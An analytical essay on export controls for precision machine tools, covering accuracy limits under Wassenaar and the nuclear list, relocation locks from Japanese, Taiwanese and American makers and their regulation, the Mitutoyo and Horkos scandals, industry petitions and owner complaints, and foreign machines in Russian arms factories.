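Another machine, with a better screw but more scatter (*s* = 0.3 µm), might have average errors between 0 and 1 µm on the way out and 0.5 µm lower on the way back. Its repeatability is 1.2 µm and its positioning accuracy is 3.3 µm, so the nuclear list controls it but Wassenaar does not.

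Much of the case for the newer measure, repeatability, is that software correction doesn't change it. A controller can store a table of known errors and correct for them. If the owner of the first machine loaded a perfect table, its average errors would fall to zero and its positioning accuracy would improve from 8.2 to 1.2 µm without any mechanical change. Its repeatability would still be 0.8 µm, because the table cannot remove random error, which the association attributes to things like temperature changes, vibration, friction, metal chips and the drag of hoses and cables.

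The rules try to close this gap by requiring makers to test positioning accuracy with every available correction switched on. Japan also controls the correction data for slack and screw errors as technology under the nuclear entry, though not under the Wassenaar one. But this data is much easier to send abroad than a milling machine, and a buyer with a laser could presumably measure the errors and produce it themselves.

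The nuclear list has kept the older measure through three later editions of the standard. The 1997 edition replaced 3*s* with 2*s*, so a maker that follows a newer edition gets a figure that makes its machine look more accurate, 7.8 µm instead of 8.2 µm for the first machine above. Under the EU list, such makers are to consult their national authorities. The Japanese association's course mentions what the trade ministry plans to do once the nuclear entry moves to repeatability, but gives no date.

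### Building and testing to the limit

An export limit gives manufacturers a reason to sell products that fall just below the limit. Kongsberg designed a two-axis version of its controller for eastern customers, and its exports were legal as long as it shipped that version. Nvidia later did the same with AI chips. It slowed the data links on one of its best chips to meet the American limits of October 2022 and sold the result to China as the A800. The US tightened the limits a year later.

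An exporter who wants to avoid needing a licence for a machine tool benefits from a poor test result. Warming up the machine greatly improves its readings. In an example from the association's testing guideline, the repeatability readings at the two ends of an axis were between 3.9 and 5.6 µm over the first five round trips, and between 0.3 and 1.2 µm after 55 trips. Testing a machine cold could therefore make it appear far too imprecise to be controlled. Under the guideline, members should keep the machine running until the readings settle, or for four hours if they do not, and keep the temperature within one degree.

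Authorities may also accept a five-machine average for a whole model, so a model that averages 1.0 µm would be free of the 0.9 µm limit even if one of the five had measured 0.8 µm. Makers should confirm the average every eighteen months if it is within 0.7 µm of the limit. The governments that drafted the rule evidently expected models to cluster near the limit, or to improve without the governments being told.

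A lock requirement that applies only to listed machines has the same limits as the list. A machine that tests at 1.0 µm leaves the factory without a lock, while one that tests at 0.9 µm must have one, even though the practical difference between them may be small.

### Russia's veto and the lists outside it

The Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor, can update its control limits only if its members agree. Russia, the country from which COCOM was mainly meant to withhold advanced technology, has been a member since the arrangement began and can therefore block additions to the list. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 members, including Russia and Ukraine but not China.

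Russia is still a member of Wassenaar, and its membership has become a practical problem since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a 2025 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that a Russian veto kept several proposed items off the list, and that a growing number of states and the EU adopted controls on them anyway. From January 2024, American and European officials discussed either expelling Russia or carrying on without it, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), which calls the idea "Wassenaar minus one".

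The EU used its own law to get round the Wassenaar veto. In a January 2024 policy paper, described in Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*, the European Commission asked for a way to list items that most Wassenaar members supported but a few had blocked. It first added such items to the EU list in September 2025, according to Stratfor's *EU* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. Stratfor calls the step unilateral, which is a little strong, because EU member states had endorsed the items (University of Liège, 2025) and the Commission bases its power partly on commitments those states had made as Wassenaar members (European Commission, 2025).

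The EU expanded its control list again in 2026. The additions include equipment for making and inspecting chips, some advanced computing chips, and rotary encoders, which measure how far a shaft has turned, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Some came from ordinary decisions by Wassenaar and two other groups, and others from the extra commitments. *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the customs-software company AEB, dates the list's publication to 19 November. Britain planned a similar update for early December. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) attributes the changes on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing to the government's "wider international commitments", and separates them from the changes that the groups had agreed.

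Wassenaar members can still agree on changes for less contentious goods. In December 2025 they revised entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. The chair's summary lists no change to machine tools. If the 0.9 µm limit proved too loose, the members would need Russia's consent to tighten it for everyone, and Russian arms factories are looking abroad for machine tools.

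Separate national lists can achieve most of what a common list would, as long as they closely match and the main producers all adopt them. But each government then has to update its list as the others change theirs, and a chip or machine that needs a licence in one country may not need one in another. Rules requiring locks would have the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree, because a buyer who dislikes the lock has a reason to look for a country without the rule even when he could get a licence.

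### Denial, cost and delay

An export control can keep a product from a buyer permanently, make it more expensive to get, or delay its arrival. People arguing about COCOM tend not to distinguish between these effects.

There is little sign that the controls completely denied the Soviet Union western technology. Wrubel cites American estimates from the mid-1980s that this technology had helped as many as 5,000 Soviet military research projects, and that the Soviet Union had illicitly obtained 30,000 pieces of advanced equipment and 40,000 technical documents since the late 1970s. Much of this evidence comes from agencies that were arguing for tighter controls, and a count of what leaked does not show what the Soviet Union would have bought without them. Still, the estimates are hard to reconcile with complete denial, and the Soviet Union did get the five-axis milling machines it wanted, from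 France.

The case that the controls raised the cost of getting western technology is stronger, though nobody seems to have estimated by how much. Wrubel mentions an estimate of about 2,000 agents, smugglers and middlemen working to obtain western technology. Some would have been stealing secrets anyway, but a country that could buy openly would have needed fewer of them. Machines bought illegally may also be harder to use. Gustafson, an analyst cited by Wrubel, argued that the Soviet Union was bad at benefiting from imported finished products. The Leningrad shipyard is a partial counterexample because its machines worked, but foreign engineers installed them and trained its operators.

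Whether COCOM caused delay depends on the machine. When Toshiba Machine turned down its first Soviet inquiry in the mid-1970s, a French firm apparently took the order, so the refusal probably gained little time. The nine-axis machines did not arrive until 1983. The years between count as a delay caused by COCOM only if the Soviet buyers had wanted nine axes from the start, and there is no evidence that they did.

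In most of these cases, the outcome depended on whether rival suppliers existed. American law therefore let exporters claim an exception for "foreign availability" when the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique from COCOM's time, argued that American producers had lost their monopoly on numerically controlled machine tools and that refusing licences no longer kept such products out of circulation. Later, an opinion piece in American Machinist complained that the American embargo on five-axis machines for China was "mostly unilateral" and that European competitors had taken advantage of it. "Embargo" is an exaggeration if it refers to refusals, since the Commerce Department seldom denied a licence for such machines.

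The 2009 study by Watts and colleagues is more useful because it separates types of machine. It found that China had caught up in the straight-line accuracy of milling machines but not of grinding machines. Controls on milling machines therefore mostly hurt exporters, while controls on grinding machines could still hold a buyer back. The finding is now seventeen years old, and China has since become the world's largest producer of machine tools, although production volume is weak evidence of the highest accuracy. Straight-line accuracy in a new machine is also not enough for a factory, which needs the machine to stay accurate for years and its controller to coordinate the axes well enough to use that accuracy.

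Defenders of controls can accept nearly all of this and still think the lists were worth having. According to a press account that Wrubel cites, the West relied on better technology to offset the Soviet advantage in numbers of weapons. On that view, the aim was to stay ahead, and a five-year delay in the Soviet bloc getting a machine was a success if western industry advanced in the meantime. This is a good argument, and stronger than critics of leaky controls usually allow. But it depends on the control having caused the delay, and there is little evidence of that for COCOM's machine tools.

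The argument may apply better to AI chips. A good milling machine can work for decades, so a buyer who gets one three years late loses only a small part of its useful life. When a chip arrives three years late, there are already newer models. So a lock that only delayed a smuggler by a year or two would be more useful on a chip than on a milling machine, unless the smuggler could buy an unlocked equivalent from another supplier.

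## How relocation locks on machine tools work

A control list determines which machine tools need an export licence, but it has little effect on a licensed machine that the owner later moves or resells. Some makers began addressing this years before Japan first wrote a rule on relocation locks. According to Vernyi's *Machine Tools as WMDs*, Marubeni Citizen-Cincom, which sells Citizen's lathes, started fitting relocation detectors to machines bound for Asian countries in 2001 and made them standard on all its new machines in April 2007.

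Mazak announced in December 2007 that it was putting detectors on every machine it built. American Machinist's report of the announcement calls this the first use of the technology to prevent breaches of American and Japanese export restrictions. Vernyi's account of Citizen contradicts that, unless Citizen first had some other purpose. A later industry petition to Japan's trade ministry, METI, quotes a 2007 notice in which the ministry praised the active attitude to export control shown by makers that were introducing detectors.

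### Mitutoyo and Horkos

Two scandals drew attention to illicit exports of Japanese precision equipment in these years. The first involved Mitutoyo, which makes measuring machines rather than machine tools. A factory making uranium centrifuges needs both, because it has to check its cylinders as precisely as it cuts them.

In 1993 Japan refused Mitutoyo a licence to sell measuring machines to Iran, and the company's leaders set up a committee to find ways around the controls. Lieggi and Toki's *The Mitutoyo Case* describes a program, which the company code-named "COCOM", that made the machines appear less accurate than they were, so that they seemed not to need a licence. A subsidiary elsewhere, for example in Germany, then sent the customer the real software, and Mitutoyo staff from Japan installed it. The method closely resembles the conversion Kongsberg's employees reportedly carried out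 in Leningrad.

International nuclear inspectors found Mitutoyo equipment in Libya in 2003 and 2004. According to Toki and Lieggi (2008), Mitutoyo exported two machines to a Malaysian firm in 2001 through its Singapore subsidiary. The firm made centrifuge parts for the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, and one of Khan's associates then sent the machines to Libya through Dubai. Japanese investigators thought Mitutoyo might have exported as many as 10,000 devices without proper licences over ten years, though most probably went to civilian users.

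In June 2007 a court fined Mitutoyo 45 million yen (about $350,000) and gave four former executives suspended sentences. The government also barred the company from exporting anything for six months and restricted its exports of computer-controlled measuring machines for another two and a half years (Quality Magazine, *Industry News*, 2007).

If the two machines had had relocation locks, the locks would have tripped on the way from Malaysia to Libya, and Khan's associate would have needed codes from Mitutoyo to unlock them. An honest maker could then have asked where the machines were. But the judge found that Mitutoyo's executives were well aware their devices might end up in nuclear weapons programmes, so Mitutoyo might have handed over the codes anyway.

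The second scandal, at Horkos, did involve machine tools. King's College London's *Export control violation by Japanese machine tool manufacturer* (2015) reports that the company exported about 650 machines without licences between 2000 and 2008, after labelling them as less capable models. Employees told police that approval took a long time. In July 2009 four people were found guilty and received sentences of one to two years. Horkos paid a fine of 47 million yen and lost the right to export for five months from 21 August.

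The shipments that seem to have started the Horkos investigation went to carmakers in South Korea and China. Officials worried that someone might resell the machines to a weapons programme, but King's College London names no case in which this happened.

Citizen's first detectors predate both scandals. The Mitutoyo case probably had more influence on Mazak's decision, or at least on how people received it, since American Machinist's editorial praising Mazak cites the case as proof that the danger was real. METI issued its first rule on locks in November 2009, while Horkos was still under its export ban, but the rule doesn't mention any company.

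### From movement to release

Makers publish only parts of the process, but these are enough to trace what happens when a machine moves from one site to another. The fullest account of the hardware is *移機檢知系統功能規格* (2024), a specification of two relocation locks from Taiwan's Precision Machinery Research and Development Center (PMC).

The process starts with a sensor on the machine, which in PMC's hardware design records acceleration, tilt and altitude. Movers have to unplug the machine first, so PMC adds a backup power supply that keeps the sensor recording while the machine is off.

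Software then determines whether the movement counts as a relocation. PMC's design estimates how far the machine has travelled and locks it if the distance exceeds a set limit. Other locks also react to shaking. According to one maker's warning label, reproduced in the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA) leaflet *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), the machine will stop working "when a vibration beyond regulation is applied" or when someone relocates it. A low vibration threshold makes it harder to move a machine gently enough to avoid the lock, but it also makes the lock more likely to trigger in an earthquake or when a forklift bumps the machine.

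Motion sensors are much better at detecting a move than at measuring one. To get distance from acceleration, the software has to add up the readings twice, first into speed and then into distance, so a constant error in the readings causes an error in distance that grows with the square of the time. If the sensor reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the distance will be off by ½ × 0.01 × *t*² metres after *t* seconds, which is 18 metres after one minute and about 65 kilometres after an hour. Software can correct much of this whenever the machine stands still, but after a long journey by road it could still give only a rough estimate of where the machine had gone.

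Once the limit is passed, the sensor signals the controller, which then prevents the machine from running. PMC lets makers block either the operating screen or "Cycle Start", the command that begins a cutting program. Machines from the American maker Haas show alarm 9191, "Machine Moved". The lock leaves the slides, spindle and motors unharmed, so it can be released quickly. For the same reason, replacing the controller removes the lock, although the new controller must then be made to run the machine accurately.

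The owner now has to ask for a code. Haas owners start with their dealer, who opens a work order and gives them a code for a phone app. In the app, the owner enters the machine's serial number and photographs the front of the machine, its serial number plate, and the front of the building with a company name, logo or address in view. Anyone with an account on the app can do this, even if the machine is not registered to that account.

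Haas staff review each submission, usually within one business day. The app doesn't tell the customer whether the machine has passed, so a dishonest customer can't use it to find out by trial and error which answers work. If the machine passes, the dealer learns that the codes are available. If not, Haas's export compliance team contacts the customer for more information.

Finally, the customer enters the code, and the machine runs again. Mazak's code changes with each move, so an owner cannot reuse an old one. Haas can also provide a code that disables the motion sensor for five days, presumably for planned moves. Five days is long enough to drive a machine across several borders. If the sensor simply resumed detecting motion afterwards, it would miss the move, and the control would depend on what Haas had checked before issuing the code.

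Haas also requires some customers to go through the location check before it installs certain options on a machine they already own. If those options include additional axes, the check would cover upgrades that make a machine more capable without moving it, which a motion sensor can't detect.

### Movement, location or a deadline

A motion sensor needs no internet connection or satellite signal, so it works in a metal-roofed workshop. But it responds in much the same way to any move. A lock that checks location could in principle let owners move their machines freely within the permitted country.

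Satellite positioning is the obvious way to detect relocation, but the signals are weak indoors and people can jam or imitate them. Moody's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* describes a Mori Seiki milling machine with a package of GPS and gyroscope sensors that shut it down if its owner moved it at all. Moody took this from another website's summary of a machinists' forum, so it is weak evidence of what was inside the machine. If the description is right, satellite positioning only supplemented motion sensing in this lock, since even a short move stopped the machine.

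Another approach uses the controller's internet connection. In the patent application *Numerical Control Device*, the controller looks up the region of its public internet address and releases the lock if it matches a stored allowed region. An owner could move the machine within that region without asking anyone. But the address only shows where traffic joins the public network, so a factory can make the machine appear to be in another country by routing its traffic through a computer there. Many workshops also keep their machines offline, and a machine without a connection could not unlock itself under this design.

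PMC's software version uses a deadline instead. The controller displays a warning three to six months after the machine leaves the factory, and the machine locks if nobody enters a valid number within seven days. This version needs no sensor, so it should be cheaper and easier to add to existing controllers.

The software version takes longer to catch a move than a motion sensor does. Suppose a lathe leaves Taiwan on 1 January and the buyer secretly moves it on 1 March. A motion sensor would lock it immediately. Under the software version, the warning would appear between 1 April and 1 July and the lock would follow a week later, so the lathe could run at the forbidden site for between five and eighteen weeks. PMC specifies only this first warning, so a maker that wanted to catch moves in later years would have to schedule more.

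If the deadlines were repeated, the design would closely resemble the operating licence proposed for AI chips. Both would allow any amount of travel before the device reaches its user.

### Japan's rules of 2009, 2010 and 2014

Japan first wrote relocation locks into its export rules to relieve exporters of part of the end-use pledge. In a sample pledge that JMTBA reproduces, the buyer promises to use the goods only for civil purposes and not to resell, transfer or re-export them without the exporter's written consent. Under a strict reading, a factory would need that consent even to move its own milling machine to a new building.

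METI's notice of 20 November 2009 relaxed this for machine tools on the nuclear-related list. If a machine had a lock, the buyer could sign a pledge that required no advance consent for moves within the same country, as long as neither the ownership of the machine nor the right to use it changed hands. The buyer still needed consent before selling the machine, passing it to another user or taking it abroad. The notice set these conditions:

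- The exporter ships the machine with the lock fitted. If the export is software for using a machine tool, the exporter supplies the lock and the software as a set.
- The maker guarantees in writing that the lock will reliably detect any move off the floor where the machine was first installed, and will then make the machine unusable. The notice gives three examples: a move to another factory, to another building on the same site, and to another floor of the same building.
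- The maker controls the password or other means of release and does not disclose it to anyone without the exporter's approval. When somebody asks for it, the maker must immediately seek the exporter's consent.
- The exporter promises that, when the maker asks, it will check whether the user has broken another specified clause of the pledge.

The exporter must therefore still consent, but later. With a lock, a user who would otherwise ask before moving the machine can move it first, and the maker then asks the exporter before it runs again. An honest factory avoids some paperwork before the move but cannot restart the machine until both the maker and the exporter have agreed.

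METI's rule does not require a lock to detect a move across the same floor, but some locks do. Mazak's requires a new code after such a move, according to American Machinist. A maker could comply with a less sensitive device, as long as it detected every move upstairs or next door.

METI also relied heavily on the companies. The maker's guarantee is the evidence that the lock works, and the notice does not provide for an official test. No official takes part in releasing a machine. When the maker exports its own products, the same firm holds the password and gives the consent, so the second approval adds little. When a trading house is the exporter, two firms are involved, but in the Toshiba-Kongsberg case both the maker and the trading house were parties to the sale.

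A revised notice replaced the first one on 18 October 2010. METI kept the conditions and the relief but extended them from one part of the list's machine-tool entry to the whole entry. It also changed "machine tool" to "goods" in most places, which suggests that it wanted to cover related equipment, probably including measuring machines like Mitutoyo's.

In 2014 the lock became compulsory for one type of sale. Makers often send machines to a local dealer who keeps them in stock until they are sold, so the final user is unknown at the time of export. On 17 March that year the ministry announced, in a Q&A on its website, that it would allow such stock sales of listed machines to a group of destinations known as the "ro" region only if the machines had locks.

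Requiring locks on machines sold from stock loosened the rules for some destinations and tightened them for others. The machine-tool subcommittee of the Center for Information on Security Trade Controls (CISTEC), a body Japan set up after the Toshiba-Kongsberg case, petitioned METI about the condition in 2015. It acknowledged that the condition had opened stock sales to China and India, among others, and called that reasonable. But it asked the ministry to drop the condition for Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam, where makers had been allowed to sell from stock without locks. According to the petition, the ministry had acted because buyers kept breaking their pledges.

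None of these rules required Japanese makers to lock every machine. A maker selling to a named customer could leave out the lock and use the ordinary pledge. JMTBA's leaflet reflects this by showing two labels, one with only a request that the owner report a resale or export, and one with an added warning that the machine contains a relocation detection system.

Makers wanted METI to reward locks further. In 2021 JMTBA and CISTEC petitioned it not to count an unauthorised move as a broken pledge if the lock had worked and the machine could not cut metal. As proof they offered three photographs: the whole machine with its control panel visible, the display showing that the lock had tripped, and the serial number. They argued that a machine in that state posed no security risk. That is true while the machine stays locked, but the photographs cannot show whether someone later obtained a code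 or replaced the controller.

### Whether American law requires the locks

People sometimes say that the US government requires relocation locks. Moody writes that the lock on the Mori Seiki mill "seems to be" an American requirement meant to keep machines out of Iran, but credits this to another website and cites no law.

The makers' announcements suggest instead that the locks were voluntary. Mazak described its detectors as a personal initiative of the company's president in Japan, and said it was going ahead even though some customers might be put off. If the law had required the detectors, Mazak would have had good reason to say so, to reassure buyers that competitors' machines would have locks too. Vernyi wrote that Mazak and Citizen were taking compliance "beyond the letter of the law", and urged other makers to follow. Vernyi also wrote American Machinist's editorial on Mazak, which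 says much the same, so the two pieces count as a single opinion.

Both editorials appeared within about a year of Mazak's announcement, so the US may have adopted a rule requiring locks since then. US officials could also make a lock a condition of a particular export licence. But Haas, an American company with an elaborate procedure for unlocking machines, cites no law requiring locks in its instructions to customers.

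On the available evidence, American law gave makers a reason to install locks but did not require them. American rules restrict where an owner may send a machine, and Mazak said that its lock would help to prevent breaches of those rules. Japan had a rule on locks, and Mori Seiki was a Japanese maker, so an American owner who heard that its lock had to do with "export rules" could easily have concluded, mistakenly, that Washington had ordered it.

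### Taiwan's designs and the problem of the messenger

PMC published its two designs on 12 December 2024. In the software version, the controller's warning includes a QR code. The customer scans it with a phone, logs in to the maker's website and fills in a form. The website checks the phone's location and, if the location is acceptable, issues a number. The maker's service staff, or a firm the maker trusts, then enters the number into the controller.

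Letting the customer type in the number would be simpler, but PMC explains that it would be unsafe because someone could photograph the code and scan the picture at a permitted location. For example, if a milling machine had been moved to a forbidden factory, its operator could send the photograph to a colleague at the registered factory, who would scan it there. The phone's location would be accurate and permitted, so the website would issue the number for the colleague to send back, even though the machine was somewhere else.

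PMC offers the option of a code that keeps changing, but this helps only a little, because it shows only that somebody has seen the screen recently. A picture of the code can be sent by phone in seconds, so the code would have to expire almost at once to stop the trick, and honest customers would then struggle to scan it in time. PMC therefore says that makers must combine the software with visits by their own staff or other trusted people, who confirm where the machine is and enter the number themselves.

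The hardware version also relies on a visit, but someone at the maker's office supervises it. A service engineer takes a laptop to the machine and connects it to both the controller and the internet. A reviewer in Taiwan takes remote control of the laptop and checks the laptop's position on a map, the machine's position and how far the machine has moved. If these match what the customer has said, the reviewer unlocks the machine and records its new location.

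The laptop also only relays information, but it is harder to separate from the machine because it must be connected to the controller while the reviewer watches. A determined cheat might still extend that connection over a network. The hardware version's main advantage is that its sensor stores thirty days of motion data from the machine itself. If a customer claims to have moved a lathe to the building next door, but the record shows two days of road vibration and a climb over a mountain pass, the reviewer has good reason to refuse. However, a slow sea voyage or a month in a warehouse could push the start of the journey out of the record.

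Haas's procedure falls somewhere between the two. The same trick that works on the QR code would work if Haas checked only the phone's position, but the customer must also photograph the machine and its serial number plate. To cheat, someone would need convincing pictures that seem to show the machine somewhere it isn't, perhaps made by fixing its plate to another machine of the same model. This would be harder than forwarding a picture of a screen, and the compliance team might notice.

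For AI chips, the same problem arises if a nearby computer reports the location on the chip's behalf. Timing a signed reply from the chip is meant to avoid relying on that computer, but it works only if the signing key cannot leave the chip. PMC instead puts a trusted person beside the machine, so the check is only as reliable as that person.

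## What makers, exporters and owners report about relocation locks

When a machine is moved, a trusted person has to visit it, and somebody has to pay for the visit. In 2014 METI made locks a condition of selling listed machine tools from a dealer's stock in many countries, and within a year Japanese exporters were complaining about the expense. Their petitions to METI and machine owners' posts on internet forums are the main public accounts of what relocation locks are like in practice. Most of the writers wanted looser rules or no locks.

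### Small lathes and travelling engineers

CISTEC's machine-tool subcommittee based its February 2015 petition to METI partly on a survey of its own industry. One respondent said a lock would leave small lathes completely unable to compete on cost. The petition gives no prices, but a sensor and its backup battery presumably cost about the same on any machine, so they add a larger percentage to the price of a cheap one. A $2,000 lock (an invented figure) would add 4% to the price of a $50,000 lathe and 0.4% to the price of a $500,000 five-axis mill.

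The claim of "no competitiveness at all" is probably too strong, because Citizen is known for small lathes and the company selling them had made locks standard almost eight years earlier.

The complaint about service is more convincing. METI's 2010 notice restricts who may have the code but doesn't require a visit. Firms nevertheless told CISTEC that limits on who could enter the code forced companies without a local service network to send staff from Japan. A large maker with engineers in Bangkok might unlock a lathe in Thailand in a morning, while a small maker would need to pay for a flight and lose an engineer for several days. Stock sales make this worse because, if the lock is already active at the dealer's premises, moving the machine to a legitimate customer triggers it.

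Firms also objected that honest dealers were being penalized for other people's breaches. CISTEC wanted METI to be stricter only with the dealers responsible for them. That would be fairer, but METI can identify a bad dealer only after a machine has been diverted, and the people behind a banned dealership can open another under a new name.

CISTEC asked for relief only in Taiwan and six Southeast Asian countries, arguing that they had close ties with Japan and were not involved in developing nuclear weapons. But whether a country is developing nuclear weapons is a poor guide to where machines sold there will go next. Mitutoyo's machines had reached Khan's network through Singapore and Malaysia, two of the seven.

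### What counts as a broken pledge

A buyer can break its pledge without the machine reaching a weapons factory. Japanese exporters have used two forms of pledge. The older form requires the buyer to get consent before moving, reselling or re-exporting a machine. The newer form generally requires consent only for re-export, and for resale if the machine was sold from stock. If a factory bought one lathe under each form, directly from the exporter rather than from stock, and then sold both to the workshop next door without consent, it would break only the older pledge.

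In March 2015 CISTEC asked METI to let customers list all their old pledges and switch them to the newer terms with a single declaration (CISTEC 2015). This would have saved companies and officials some work. It would also have allowed some future sales that would have breached the old pledges.

Moving machines across borders caused similar trouble. A factory in Croatia needed prior consent to send a listed Japanese machine tool to certain other EU countries, although EU rules let the machine move freely. CISTEC warned that this could lead to careless breaches, and in November 2021 METI moved Croatia into a more favoured group of countries. The industry's petitions give no figures for how many breaches were harmless ones like these and how many were attempts to supply a forbidden user.

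### The 2021 petition and METI's answer

In October 2021 CISTEC and the machine-tool builders' association, JMTBA, told METI that machine tools accounted for almost all breaches of end-use pledges, and called the situation deeply worrying. The claim is credible because trade bodies have little reason to exaggerate it, but they gave no numbers. The share also depends on how many of the goods sold under pledges are machine tools. A lathe can be sold several times in its life, and the owner may forget the required paperwork each time.

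Locks may increase the number of recorded breaches. An owner who moves a mill without permission can keep quiet about it unless a lock forces them to contact the maker to get it running again. Some of the breaches that embarrassed the industry may therefore have come to light because locks disabled the machines as intended.

Exporters who discovered an unauthorised move had to file a breach report and could then receive corrective guidance from METI. If the lock had worked, the petitioners wanted the exporter to apply for consent in the usual way instead, without receiving guidance. They wanted this even when the user had moved the machine while the exporter was still consulting METI, which suggests that some users did not wait for an answer.

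They offered three photographs as proof, showing the machine, its display and its serial number. Together, these link the locked screen to the machine named in the licence. But the petition doesn't require the photographs to prove when or where they were taken, so METI would still depend on the exporter for both.

METI responded within about four months, giving the industry the procedure it wanted. According to CISTEC's annual report, METI changed its rules on 18 February 2022 so that exporters could apply for consent to a re-export or resale even after discovering that it had already happened, provided the machine has a working relocation lock. The report does not mention the exemption from corrective guidance or state that such moves no longer count as breaches.

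The change gives exporters a reason to fit locks and less reason to hide that their customers have moved machines. It also gives customers less reason to ask before moving a machine, since they may still get consent afterwards. Officials can't rule on a move that an exporter conceals, so this seems a reasonable trade as long as the machine stays locked while they decide.

Broken pledges remained a concern three years later. In February 2025, 540 people, most of them online, attended JMTBA's course for newcomers to export control. The course explained how to apply to METI for a licence, but two of its nine topics were examples of breaches and what makers and the association were doing to reduce them. This suggests that the association did not consider the problem solved, though the syllabus doesn't show whether breaches had become rarer.

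### Owners' complaints

Owners' accounts come mostly from internet forums, where people post under pseudonyms and often repeat what they have read elsewhere. Nobody has verified the stories below, so they are better evidence of what worries owners than of how often the events they describe happen.

The most specific complaint is about delay. A commenter on Boing Boing's *North Korea owes its nukes to the amazing, flexible CNC mill* passed on a post from someone at a company with eight machining centres, whose support service had said that unlocking them would take a month. In *High end CNC machines lock down when moved*, an electronics forum discussion started by tesla500 (2014), another user reported that the owner of a locked machine hadn't known he would need a code and had to wait up to a month for one. That owner seems to be the person whose Mori Seiki mill Moody wrote about. The two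 stories may well describe the same company, so it is safer to count them as one case.

If each of the eight machines normally earned $80 an hour for 160 hours a month, the company would lose about $100,000 of work during a month-long delay. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the delay could cost far more than the lock.

Locks can be released faster than this. Haas usually reviews a request within one business day. Japanese makers following METI's conditions must also wait for the exporter's consent. If they then have to send an engineer, the owner could plausibly wait several weeks, even when nobody suspects the owner of wrongdoing.

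One contributor to the discussion that tesla500 started thought free reactivation by phone or online, with some allowance for short moves, would remove most of the nuisance. Another suggested that a moved machine should keep running with its accuracy reduced below the export limit. An honest owner could then do rougher work while waiting for the code, and a smuggler would have only a machine that needed no licence. Making the reduction hard to reverse is difficult, since Mitutoyo's staff undid a similar disguise by installing other software.

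Commenters often worried about fees. They guessed that makers would charge for codes or insist on an expensive maintenance contract, but none described a payment that anyone had made. Moody repeated a claim from Boing Boing that makers were using the locks to help repossess machines from customers who had fallen behind on their leases. A reader replying to Boing Boing's *High-end CNC machines can't be moved without manufacturers' permission* found no evidence for this and pointed out that a lock triggered by movement does not affect a debtor who leaves the machine where it is. The lock could still stop a debtor from hiding or selling the machine, so the claim is possible but unsupported.

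The same reader argued that a maker who used locks to push customers around would quickly lose them to its many competitors. That may be true of new customers, but the owner of a locked machine cannot get the code from a rival. The reader also wrote that DMG Mori, the group that includes Mori Seiki, fitted locks to machines from Japan and Germany but not to those it built in the United States for American buyers. If so, this is further evidence that American law did not require the locks.

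The owners' most serious worry is dependence on the maker, because machine tools last so long. The user tesla500 feared that a machine would become worthless after its next move if the maker had gone out of business or taken a dislike to the owner. A commenter on Moody's article described working on CNC machines 20 to 30 years old whose control systems came from companies that no longer existed. Another commenter suggested settling the matter in the purchase contract. That would protect the first owner, but a contract with a bankrupt company is of little use unless someone else can also release the lock.

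Second-hand buyers are in a weaker position because they may have no relationship with the maker. One commenter on Boing Boing advised hobbyists to buy a used machine cheaply and, if the dealer refused to unlock it, to replace the controller and accept somewhat worse performance, which a smuggler could also do. If locks lower the resale price of machines whose owners cannot get a code, anyone able to work around the lock can buy those machines for less.

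Some commenters defended the locks, arguing that a mill needs careful levelling after a move and that a lock forces the owner to call a technician before the machine turns out faulty parts. Others replied that a warning on the screen would be enough for that purpose.

Forum users also claimed that smugglers had already defeated the locks. One said that machines with hacked motion sensors were running in countries where they were not supposed to be. Another had heard from a salesman that machines installed in Britain had turned up in Iran, but didn't say whether they had locks. Neither user gave a model, date or serial number, so both claims remain rumours.

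Complaints about false alarms are hard to find. Forum users joked about earthquakes, but none described a lock that had tripped on a machine nobody had moved. CISTEC's 2015 petition doesn't mention false alarms either, even though Indonesia, the Philippines and Taiwan all have frequent earthquakes. Perhaps false alarms were rare, or they bothered exporters less than the price of the lock and the flights.

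### The missing figures

There are no public figures on how many locks makers have fitted, how often the locks trip, how often they trip when they shouldn't, or how many people have defeated them. Without these figures, even a well-run release system is hard to judge.

Suppose makers have 10,000 machines abroad with relocation locks. In one year, 290 owners move their machines for legitimate reasons, ten smugglers move theirs to forbidden factories, and 50 locks trip by mistake. The makers receive 350 requests for unlock codes, about 3% of them from smugglers. A clerk who approved every request would be right 97% of the time but would stop no smuggling. If another twenty smugglers replaced the controller and never asked for a code, they would not appear in the makers' records.

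Makers could therefore learn only part of what they need from their own files. They would need to publish how many locks they had fitted in each country, what triggered each lock, how long each release took, and what happened after they refused a code. Somebody would also have to visit a random sample of machines fitted with locks, including those whose owners had never asked for a code, to find out how many had gone missing or had new controllers.

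The best test of whether locks prevent diversion would compare similar machines with and without them. METI's 2014 condition allows this comparison, because makers had been selling unlocked machines from stock in the seven destinations named in the petition and then had to start fitting locks. Investigators could look for machines sold there shortly before and after the change. They would have to trace both groups by serial number and visit, because a count of reported breaches would miss many moves of unlocked machines. Exporters' licence applications and breach reports should give METI an initial list of machines to trace.

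## Machine tools in Russian arms factories since 2022

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has had to equip its arms factories without open sales from most of the countries that make the best machine tools. Ukrainian intelligence officers, journalists and trade analysts have used factory videos, customs records and leaked letters to track the machines it still gets. They have published much about where the machines go but very little about which had locks.

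### Machines on film and on paper

Ukraine's military intelligence agency, known as GUR or HUR, keeps a public database of foreign machine tools it has identified in Russian arms plants. The database listed 1,104 machines in August 2024, according to GUR's *Ukraine launches portal "Tools of war in the weapon of the aggressor"* (2024). By the following year it listed almost 1,400, at 169 enterprises, according to The Defense Post. GUR added 50 machines in January 2026 (ArmyInform's *DIU releases data on fifty foreign machine tools* (2026)) and another 30 items in October. Of those 30, 17 came from outside China, according to Vivdych's *Ukrainian intelligence says Russia’s missile makers use gear from seven countries* (2026).

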